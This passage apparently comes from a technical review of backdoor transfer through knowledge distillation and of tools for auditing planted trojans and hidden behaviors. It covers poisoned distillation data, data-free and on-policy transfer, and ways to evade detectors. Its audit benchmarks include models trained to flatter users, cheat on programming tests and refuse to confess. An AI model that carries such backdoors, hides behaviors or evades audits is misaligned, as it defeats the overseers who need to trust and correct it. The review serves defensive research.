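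When Chen and colleagues replaced their trigger with a white patch, the ASR in students fell to between 1.0% and 2.1%. They suggest that their optimization is unstable and needs a good starting point. A simpler explanation, in line with the objection, is that a white patch doesn't fool clean students.

To test the objection, Wang and Zhao built a simplified version of SCAR that doesn't simulate a student. As they allowed stronger triggers, the gain on a clean teacher rose from 14.4 to 89.8 points, and the ASR in students that matched outputs rose from 4.5% to 87.1%. When they used their own weak trigger, the attack failed, with an ASR of about 2%.

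This simplified version leaves out the simulated student, which matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing it lowered the ASR from 86–100% to 31–83% in students that matched outputs. The simulation may plant a real response to the trigger, or it may only stop the teacher's resistance from passing to the student. Testing SCAR's exact trigger on clean students would show how often it works without a backdoored teacher. Chen and colleagues list an ASR of 0% for clean models but don't specify which trigger they used. Exactly zero would be very surprising for a trigger they had optimized to fool clean models.

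Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to Wang and Zhao, but they had already conceded part of the point. In their appendix, they write that the trigger "resembles a targeted universal adversarial perturbation" and that its ability to transfer between similar models may contribute significantly to the attack. In their conference slides, they call it a "natural backdoor trigger pattern", so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a backdoor.

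The results of repairing the teacher also fit the objection. Neural attention distillation, a repair method from Li, Lyu and colleagues, cut BackWeak's success rate in one student from 97.5% to 3.3%, although the teacher's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 70.7%. When Chen and colleagues applied the same method to a SCAR teacher, the trigger still worked 89.2% to 99.9% of the time in its students. They present this as a sign that SCAR is robust, but if clean students are vulnerable anyway, repairing the teacher can't be expected to protect them.

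### Which survival claims remain

ADBA's success on CIFAR-10 is no longer good evidence that students inherit backdoors, and it is unclear whether SCAR's success is until someone tests its trigger on clean students. The language-model attack by Cheng and colleagues needs the same test because it also uses a shadow model's gradients to choose its trigger. In sentiment analysis, for example, this method could find words that any classifier associates with the target label.

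BackWeak passes the control, as do the image watermarks of Mei, Xiao, Jia and their colleagues, who all compared their marked networks with unmarked ones. Lee and colleagues don't report ASR for clean models in their main comparison, but their triggers probably aren't adversarial perturbations, because they didn't optimize them to push a clean model toward the target class.

In language models, De Muri and colleagues' French trigger passes the clean-teacher control, and their harmful-answer results pass it in part.

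A clean-teacher control also guards against poisoned distillation data, provided both students train on the same data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) poisons the distillation data by adding a trigger to images that already push a clean teacher toward the target label. The student learns to respond to the trigger even though the teacher has no backdoor.

Even when the teacher contributes, the student may not have learned the same backdoor. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen teachers to refuse when a prompt ended in a particular two-letter string, but the teachers also refused 99% of the time when it ended in a different one. Their students refused 95% of the time with the right string and 44% with the wrong ones, so they had learned a narrower rule. Gemma teachers responded to the string anywhere in the prompt, but students trained with the string at the end responded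 only when it was there. Students trained without a teacher had the same restriction, so it must have come from the data.

*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) isolates the teacher's contribution in another way, by keeping the triggered data and changing only the teacher's signal. The students train on their own replies, and the paper compares the original signal with versions that remove or misdirect it. The results indicate that a backdoor forms in the student when the trigger consistently shifts the teacher's probabilities in the same direction.

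## How much of the trigger the distillation data must contain

De Muri and colleagues attribute their students' loss of the six standard backdoors to the rarity of the trigger words. If trigger exposure explains the conflicting results more generally, backdoor transfer should be close to zero when the distillation data contains no triggers and rise as the data contains more of them.

Mansurov and colleagues also tested distillation with almost no exposure to the trigger. They trained students on sequences of numbers to match the logits of the teachers that had the common-word trigger. The students refused only 2.0% to 9.0% of triggered prompts, far fewer than after distillation on everyday questions, and the two Gemma students refused barely more often than before distillation.

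Exposure to the trigger can't be the whole explanation, because some students keep a trigger that their distillation data never contained, such as the made-up word "BadMagic" or Wang and Zhao's faint image pattern. Experiments that keep the teacher fixed and change only the data test the effect of exposure more fairly.

### Distilling without the original data

People often distill a model without its training data, for example because privacy law protects the original images. They use synthetic or unrelated images instead, a practice called data-free distillation. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) planted ten backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers and distilled each classifier in four ways. One method used 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, two generated synthetic images during training, and one used patches cut from a single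 large image.

Distillation on the ordinary images didn't pass on the ten backdoors. The highest attack success rate was 17.8%, and seven were below 5%. Each of the other three methods passed on between three and eight backdoors with a success rate above 90%. With ZSKT, one of the methods that generate images, three triggers worked 93.9% to 96.9% of the time, three worked 37.8% to 74.4%, and four worked at most 17.5%.

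The students trained on ordinary images are also a rough control for whether the triggers act as adversarial perturbations, which can fool a network that has no backdoor. These students rarely responded to the triggers, so the triggers don't fool every network. Students distilled from a clean teacher on synthetic images would have been a better control, because training on synthetic data might make a network easier to fool in general.

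Hong and colleagues propose two causes: the search for useful images can produce the trigger, and the teacher's answers to strange images can carry traces of the backdoor. The search looks for an image $x$ on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible,

$$\max_x\;\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big),$$

where $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are their probabilities for each label. Such images are useful because the student has most to learn from them.

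Early in training, the student has no backdoor and gives an image the same label with or without the trigger. When the teacher and student agree on an ordinary image, the divergence between them is near zero. If adding the trigger makes the teacher 99% sure of the target label while the student still gives that label 1%, the divergence rises to about 4.5. The search changes the image in small steps that increase disagreement, so it can produce something like the trigger even if no one knows what the trigger is. The student then trains on this image with the teacher's answer, much as it would on a poisoned example.

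This argument shows only that the search *could* find the trigger. A defense by Hong and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They scrambled the order of the channels in the teacher's last layers, which disrupts most ordinary predictions but often leaves a backdoor working, because a backdoor relies on only a few channels. They then penalized the search for producing images that the teacher labeled the same way after the scrambling. The attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets-style patch fell from 87.8% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.2%. For a trigger that resembles a watermark, the ASR fell only from 93.9% to 57.0%. Images that activate the backdoor therefore seem to explain nearly all the transfer of the patch, but the evidence for the watermark is weaker.

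The patches from a single image must work differently, since they contain no trigger and nobody chose them to maximize disagreement. Distilling on them still passed on the BadNets-style backdoor at 99.6% and the watermark at 100%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher's predictions on such odd images are uncertain, and that some of the images partly activate the neurons that respond to the trigger.

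To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's logits on triggered images from those on ordinary images. The classifier flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark, a trigger that transferred, as for one that didn't. The comparison covers only two triggers, and the same test on synthetic images gave no clear result. If the suggestion is right, a defender can't measure exposure by looking for the trigger in the data, because images that look nothing like it may produce a similar response in the teacher.

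### Counting the trigger's words

Exposure to the trigger is easier to count in text. De Muri and colleagues designed a trigger for Alpaca consisting of the words "following", "given" and "sentence". They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of these words, then distilled the student several times, restoring more of those instructions each time. The trigger worked better as more of the instructions contained at least one of the words, both for French and for harmful answers.

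Putting instructions back also gives the student more training data, but the extra data probably had little effect. On the full dataset, doubling the training from one pass to two raised the French ASR from 58.0% to only 63.8%.

A more serious concern is that Alpaca isn't quite clean, because 128 of its instructions contain all three words. The teacher may have answered some of them in French, and the student could have copied those answers. De Muri and colleagues checked this by first adding instructions with all three words, then with two, and finally with one. Most of the transfer came from instructions with one word, probably because they are by far the most common.

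Their word counts for other datasets allow a rough comparison using the same teacher and trigger. The middle column adds up the counts for the three words, so it overstates the share if any prompt contains more than one of them.

| Distillation data | Prompts with a trigger word, at most | Student's ASR for French |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9% | 10.6% |
| ShareGPT | 11% | 13.4% |
| Alpaca | 27% | 62.8% |
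| Programming | 33% | 50.2% |

Transfer is much stronger in the two datasets with more exposure, but four datasets that differ in many other ways can't establish a precise relationship. None of the mathematics prompts contains all three trigger words, so the student learned to respond to the full trigger without ever seeing it.

### When the student writes the replies

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own reply to each prompt, and the teacher gives its probabilities for every next token along the way. The student then trains to reduce

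$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T),$$

which reverses the order of teacher and student in the usual distillation loss. Since the student starts without the backdoor and never sees a reply written by the teacher, one might expect this method to be fairly safe.

*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* reports the opposite. The teachers answered harmful requests when a harmless background sentence in the prompt contained a rare word, such as "atlas" where an ordinary prompt had "map". The researchers put triggered prompts, without replies, into a set of about 10,000. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models.

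With 2%, the highest attack success rate was 89.2%, when teacher and student were both Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers also tried three conventional methods on that pair.

| Method | Who writes the replies | ASR | FTR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% | 73.3 points |
| Training on written replies | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% | 50.0 points |
| Matching probabilities, usual divergence | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% | 53.3 points |
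| Matching probabilities, reversed divergence | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% | 36.7 points |

On-policy distillation passed on the most, but its difference varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. All four methods transferred a rare-word trigger with only about 200 triggered prompts. This contrasts strongly with the standard backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' test.

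The researchers removed every harmful reply before computing the loss, to test whether the backdoor transferred only because the student happened to produce a few harmful replies that the teacher then reinforced. The attack success rate still rose with exposure in much the same way, so the teacher's probabilities must have carried the backdoor even on harmless replies.

They then tested whether the student needs the *difference* between the teacher's probabilities on clean and triggered prompts. Each triggered prompt had a clean version with the same meaning. Writing $\ell_C$ and $\ell_T$ for the teacher's log probabilities on the two versions, they replaced both with the average,

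$$M=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_C+\ell_T),$$

rescaled to give valid probabilities. The student still saw the trigger, but the teacher's signal no longer depended on it. The gap between the ASR and the FTR fell almost to zero.

Another version kept the size of the difference but swapped the two signals in half of the pairs, so the trigger no longer pushed consistently toward harmful answers. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some models the student became *more* likely to give harmful answers without the trigger.

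As expected, a student can't learn a distinction that is no longer in the teacher's outputs. But the averaging would preserve any general trace of the backdoor in those outputs, such as those that subliminal learning relies on. The near-zero gap therefore suggests that such traces contributed very little here and that nearly all the transfer came from the few triggered prompts.

### A threshold in vision-language models

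Largely the same researchers found a different pattern in models that answer questions about images or describe them. For *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse when an image had a faint texture in one corner, then used on-policy distillation with different shares of triggered images. They varied the share in steps of 2.5 percentage points around the point where the backdoor appeared.

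| Teacher and student | Share at which ASR is still 0% | ASR with 2.5 points more | ASR with 5 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B to 7B | 5% | 3.9% | 99.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B to 7B | 10% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 7B | 5% | 66.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 3B | 7.5% | 72.8% | 98.6% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 8B | 0% | 34.7% | 97.5% |
| InternVL2.5, 8B to 2B | 2.5% | 72.0% | 85.0% |

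With conventional distillation, the ASR rose much more gradually. Fu and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that student and teacher give to starting a refusal, and let $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Leaving aside how each model words its replies, the reversed divergence pushes the student's logit upward by an amount proportional to

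$$p_S(1-p_S)\big(\mathrm{logit}\,p_T-\mathrm{logit}\,p_S\big).$$

With the usual divergence, the corresponding push is simply $p_T-p_S$.

Suppose the teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability 0.0001. The usual divergence gives a push toward refusing of about 0.99, and the reversed one gives about 0.0014, which is roughly 700 times weaker. So with the reversed divergence, a student that almost never refuses is very slow at first to learn to refuse. Once its probability of refusing reaches 1%, the push is more than 60 times stronger than at the start, and the backdoor can develop quickly. The student also writes more refusals by then, so training can reinforce them more often.

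On this account, the threshold depends on how much the student has learned by the time training stops, so it isn't a fixed share of the data. In one series with 10% triggered images, the ASR was zero after 350 steps and 74.0% after 400, so anyone testing the student at step 350 would have concluded that it had lost the trigger.

In the same series, fresh replies seemed mainly to help the student pick up the trigger faster. When the student kept training on the replies it had written at the start, its ASR was 0.4% after 400 steps but 98.9% after 800, compared with 98.1% with fresh replies. The text experiments ran for only 150 steps, which may partly explain the advantage of on-policy distillation there.

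The gradient may also help explain why the text models needed so much less exposure, since their target behaviors were perhaps more likely to begin with. In sentiment classification, for example, the wrong label is one of only two answers, and the trigger flipped the label more than 90% of the time with 2% exposure. A pirate writing style, which students presumably never use unprompted, transferred at 69% to 77%. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

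Fu and colleagues also transferred a backdoor with no triggered images in the distillation data. They trained a teacher to raise the probability of refusal words when a faint texture covered the whole image, while still answering normally. They think some ordinary photographs, which also contain texture, weakly activate the same response. The student refused 73.0% of textured images and 5.0% of the others. The training target for the teacher's refusal probability was only 20%, so it isn't obvious why imitation would produce so many refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear.

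### When the data create the backdoor

Distillation data can also give a student a backdoor that its teacher lacks. Adding a white square to pictures of deer and labeling them as frogs works poorly, because a clean teacher still classifies them as deer and its outputs counteract the false label. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* describes an attack that instead adds the square to pictures of deer altered so that the clean teacher already mistakes them for frogs. The label and the teacher's answer are then both "frog", and the student learns to associate the square with that label. The attack reportedly remains effective when the attacker poisons 10% of one class, which in CIFAR-10 is about 500 images, or 1% of the training set.

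The rest of the data also affects whether a student learns from a few poisoned examples. Sumit and colleagues trained small Qwen students on the same 150 triggered prompts, each paired with the same refusal. The students refused 62% of triggered prompts when the backdoored teacher had written the other 2,850 replies, but only about 10% when humans had written them. The researchers suggest that a student fits its own model family's writing more easily, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few unusual examples.

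### Looking for disagreement on purpose

An auditor who wants a surrogate to keep rare behavior could put the trigger in its training data, as Antoun and colleagues did with their sparse autoencoders, but this requires knowing the trigger. Hong and colleagues studied a search for disagreement between the original model and the surrogate, which requires only the two models. They treat this process as a security risk, but it might also be useful for an audit.

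Hong and colleagues found that triggers can transfer through ZSKT, but not reliably. Only three of ten triggers reached an ASR above 90% in the student, and several that spread across the whole image transferred poorly. When the teacher had 40 layers instead of 16, the student's ASR for the BadNets-style patch fell from 96.9% to 4.6%. On traffic signs, all the triggers they tested transferred. They suggest that a network needs less of its capacity for such simple images, which leaves more room for trigger features that the search can exploit.

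This kind of search also finds mistakes that nobody planted. For example, a clean teacher classifies the altered deer pictures as frogs. Training on such images might make a surrogate match the original more closely, including its mistakes, but a large disagreement between the two isn't evidence of a backdoor.

The search is harder in language models because it can't change a word by tiny amounts, as it can an image, to increase the disagreement step by step. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token sequences, so the search would need some sign of progress when it finds one word of the trigger. A trigger like T-MTB might provide this because each of its words slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities, but a trigger that has no effect until it is complete would not.

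On-policy distillation doesn't solve this problem, because the student writes only the replies and someone still has to supply a prompt that contains the trigger. If the auditor has a large collection of real prompts that might contain the trigger, she could adapt a defense from the text experiments. The researchers replaced rare words with synonyms and compared the teacher's probabilities for the original and rewritten prompts. When the two differed too much, they trained the student on the probabilities for the rewritten prompt, which cut the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0%.

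An auditor could use the same comparison for the opposite purpose, giving extra weight to prompts where a synonym changes the teacher's answer. She could also read those prompts herself. If one contains the trigger, she may find it before training any surrogate.

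## Planted trojans as a test of interpretability tools

Researchers can measure how much a tool helps an auditor find a trigger by training a trojan into a network, keeping its trigger secret from the auditor, and comparing her answer with the trigger they chose. They can't make this comparison with an ordinary flaw, because nobody knows the correct answer. A fair test also includes clean models, because a tool that reports a trojan in every network is useless.

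Studies define success differently. The investigator may have to locate the trigger within an input, name it, or suppress its effect, and a tool that helps with one may not help with the others.

### Locating a trigger and undoing its effect

Many explanation methods for image classifiers produce a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that mattered most to the network's answer. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 classifiers and tested seven explanation methods. They gave each method images that already carried the trigger and drew a box around the region it highlighted. If $B$ is the box around the true trigger and $B'$ is the box from the saliency map, the score for locating the trigger is the intersection over union,

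$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area}(B\cap B')}{\text{area}(B\cup B')}.$$

To score suppression, they replaced the pixels inside $B'$ with those of the original image. The recovering rate is the share of images that the network then classified correctly.

Suppose the trigger is a square of 20 by 20 pixels, and a box of 50 by 50 pixels contains it. The IoU is $400/2500=0.16$, but restoring the pixels in the box removes the whole trigger. A box that covers half of the trigger and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, but the remaining half may still activate the backdoor. The results show both patterns. On a ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 100%. On VGG-16, an older network, with a 60-pixel trigger, a method that covers up parts of the image in turn had an IoU of 0.54 and a recovering rate of 45%.

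No method was best at locating the trigger in every network. LIME was best at suppressing it, with the highest recovering rate in 22 of the 36 networks. LIME fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs on altered copies of one image. The recovering rate alone overstates how well a method works, because a box around the entire picture would remove any trigger. An investigator outside a laboratory would also rarely have an untriggered copy of the picture to restore from.

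### Choosing the trigger from a list

A saliency map can explain only an image that the investigator already has. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore designed a test, described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, in which tools have to reconstruct the trigger without being given an image that contains it. They planted twelve trojans of three types in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

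| Type | What activates it | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji, "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain style | Jaguar, "vizsla" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | Fork, "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans work only in images of one class. For example, a green star makes the network output "orangutan" only when the star appears on a picture of a wallet.

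Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency methods on images with patch triggers. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The team then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which start from the target label and construct images or patches that push the network toward it. If the network has learned to label images containing forks as cicadas, some of the images constructed for "cicada" should look like forks.

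For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and chose the trigger from eight options. In the best case they chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If a share $p$ of the answers came from people who recognized the trigger and the rest were guesses, then

$$p+\frac{1-p}{8}=0.49,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.42$. Even that is a generous estimate of how often the tool would work in an audit, because recognizing a fork on a list is easier than naming it without one.

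A trojan that works reliably isn't necessarily easy to find. No tool helped people find the style trojans, although these worked at least as reliably as most of the others. The natural-feature trojans worked less than half the time, yet people could find them with the right tools. Images that strongly activate individual neurons inside the network helped less than images made for the target label. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually detect a trigger together, and that many of the neurons they visualized had little to do with it. None of the nine tools used sparse features, which might have avoided this problem.

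The benchmark became a contest the following year. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges, beating the 49% record and naming four secret natural-feature triggers without a list of options. Yun's team set a new record with an image generator trained to produce misleading patches. Yun's team and another entrant, Nicolson, named all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other entries named three, and one named only the spoon.

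The two entries that found everything both used a clean network. Nicolson's method ranks words by how much more they affect the trojaned network's answer than the clean one's. Investigators now seem able to find patch and natural-feature trojans when they know the target label and have a clean network for comparison. Nobody found a reliable way to recover the style trojans.

### Working backward from a known behavior

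An auditor of language models may also be able to guess a dangerous model's behavior, such as writing insecure code once deployed, without knowing what would trigger it. In August 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether an auditor could use that behavior to find the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method uses a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. Let $\bar g$ be the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the log probability of the known response, averaged over ordinary prompts. If feature $j$ has direction $d_j$, its score is

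$$s_j=d_j\cdot\bar g.$$

A high score means that adding a little of the feature makes the response more likely, so the feature may represent the trigger. The method needs the response and some ordinary prompts, but no prompts that contain the trigger.

Qin and colleagues also tried several versions of MELBO, a technique that searches for steering vectors. Some built these vectors from SAE features. The versions that didn't use the known response failed on even the simplest backdoor, so the team dropped them.

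The methods that used the response worked on all three toy backdoors. One model output "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, and the two highest-scoring features were about fruit and harvests. Another model's backdoor triggered only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simple method first found features about snow, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts that mentioned snow. The best version of MELBO found both in one step.

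In a blind test, Hua built a third model and told Qin only its response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." Qin found a short list of candidate features, wrote prompts that combined them, and worked out that the model responded to astrology together with prophetic language. The response was a strong hint, however. The fruit result is more convincing because it held even when the researchers searched with only the words "I won't answer."

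More realistic tests mostly failed. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies shouldn't eat bananas, then tried to work backward from the warning about bananas to its trigger, peanuts. The search found steering vectors that produced the warning, but they didn't reveal the trigger, because the features closest to them had nothing to do with peanuts.

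A poor match between the SAE and the model might explain this failure, since the banana model's training changed every layer. In the toy models, the team had trained only the second half of the network so that an SAE from an earlier layer would still fit. But the methods did little better on the unmodified Llama model. When the researchers worked backward from "Phobos and Deimos," the moons of Mars, the simple method placed a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers, among unrelated features, and the best version of MELBO never did.

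### Scanners that don't need sparse features

A poisoned model may reveal its trigger by repeating its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompt a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often produce near copies of their poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects phrases that recur in this text and scores each candidate $c$ by

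$$L(c)=\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(c)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(c)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(c),$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and a low value is suspicious. The first term measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, which is unusually low for real triggers. The second measures how unpredictable the output is, and the third how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers substantially.

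Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. A benchmark that accepts only the exact phrase would therefore count some useful answers as failures.

A second method fits a surrogate and uses its failure to learn the backdoor as the signal. It comes from Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, the surrogate should learn the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. The score of a new prompt $x$ is the disagreement between the two models, summed over layers:

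$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{surrogate}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is a model's activation at layer $\ell$ on the last token of the prompt.

Disagreement also rises on prompts that resemble the trigger. One model's trigger is a user expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, without the obsession, scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts. An auditor could guess the trigger by reading the highest-scoring groups.

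The method wouldn't work for an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one, but it may be fairly hard to evade for triggers with a meaning. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model, the relevant group fell from first place to 31st at one setting, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They tested this evasion on one backdoor.

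An auditor can also look for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change from fine-tuning acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ across a few clean fine-tunes:

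$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gives a language model a one-page summary of the weight change and asks it to look for a backdoor. The backdoored updates replace one web host with another.

| Method and test | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
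|---|---|---|
| Memorized data, fixed response | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Memorized data, insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | – |
| Token scores from weights | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 6 |
| Language model reading a weight summary | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |

These rates come from different models and backdoors, so they don't show which method is best. The false-alarm rates in the first and third rows are very uncertain. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none out of 13. Khilar's figure of 0 of 6 depends on a correction for the size of the weight changes. Without it, the method flagged two of the six.

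Even a false-alarm rate of 2.2% could be a problem in practice. If one update in a hundred had a backdoor, a reviewer with the rates in the last row would raise more than twice as many false alarms as correct ones.

Activation-matched fine-tuning isn't in the table because Haselhorst and colleagues report rankings instead of decisions about whole models. They score the ranking of the 518 groups on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. The ranking helps an auditor decide what to read, but some group will come first even when the model is clean. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require a rule for declaring that a model has a backdoor.

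Each method also has a clear weakness. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues depends on the model having memorized poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in the one backdoored model of theirs that they checked. Khilar's method covers models with fewer than a billion parameters, and an attacker can defeat it by penalizing the token scores during training. When Khilar tested this attack, the method recovered neither of the two triggers at any penalty strength, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

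*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two other ways to compare a fine-tuned model with its base. One keeps only the dominant direction of each weight change, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits when generating text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government program that produced widely used benchmark datasets, concludes that detection is still difficult and recommends combining several defenses.

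### How sparse autoencoders fare in audits

Some benchmarks plant a hidden habit or secret instead of a short trigger phrase. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) trains models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. In the model whose word was "smile", an SAE feature for that word fired strongly on several tokens of a reply that never used it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this into a benchmark that compares SAEs with prompting and other methods. Its auditor is a smaller language model that receives some information about the secret in advance.

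A secret word is easier to find with an SAE than a trigger is. The model has to represent the word whenever it gives a hint, so the word's feature can fire in any conversation about the game. A trigger's feature may not fire until someone includes the trigger in a prompt.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of auditing tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and offered up to ten guesses about its behavior. The agent could always chat with the model and, in most runs, had one extra tool.

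| Extra tool | Behaviors identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many opening words for replies | 51.6% |
| A second model that helps sample many user messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes many texts to continue | 58.0% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any group of models. The agent received the strongest features from 50 general prompts, after a filter removed positions where the features didn't form a coherent theme. The five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by about 4 points on models that had received the stronger training against confession.

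SAEs did help in particular cases. When the behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs through chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features pointed to AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about those subjects. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model, so the SAE wasn't necessary.

The behavior most like a backdoor was excessive praise for users who work at Anthropic. No tool that reads or changes the model's internals helped the agent find it. This is unsurprising for SAEs, since general prompts are unlikely to mention working at Anthropic. The tool that samples user messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with weaker training against confession. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The scanner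 by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on much the same weakness, since it also gets a model to reproduce its training inputs.

Results depend on the investigator as well as the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigating agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it to narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger agent might find more with SAEs, but also with simple prompting.

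*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for behaviors that nobody had planted. Agents with tools for reading activations were no better than agents that only read the transcript at predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model.

### When the test supplies the trigger

The main weakness of these benchmarks is that the researchers know the trigger and may pass some of that knowledge to the tool. Antoun and colleagues' search for Gaperon features had the same weakness.

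The tests differ greatly in how much they give away.

| Test | Triggered inputs | Target behavior | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Known | The same images without the trigger |
| Casper and colleagues, saliency | Yes | Known | – |
| Casper and colleagues, synthesis | No | Known | Eight options to choose from |
| Qin and colleagues | No | Known | An SAE for the original model |
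| Bullwinkel and colleagues | No | Only its general type | – |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, ranking | A few related prompts | Unknown | A clean model |
| Khilar | No | Unknown | The base model and clean fine-tunes |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, SAEs | No | Unknown | An SAE for the original model |

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no knowledge of the target behavior. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final check looks for a repeated response in one test and for insecure code in the other. A backdoor that did something else would need a different check.

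Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts for their 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. This seems reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for rarer subjects. They acknowledge that a general collection of prompts would be a cleaner test.

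Two of the studies that withhold triggered inputs used SAEs, and neither gives much reason to rely on them. Qin and colleagues succeeded only with toy backdoors and a known response. Sheshadri and colleagues found SAEs less useful than prompting tools that don't need access to the model's internals. Both used existing SAEs trained on the original model. An SAE trained on the suspect model might do better, but the auditor has no triggered text to train it on.

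Finding an arbitrary trigger without examples is hard for other tools too. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches in an earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, had a recall of about 0.16, no better than sampling random sentences.

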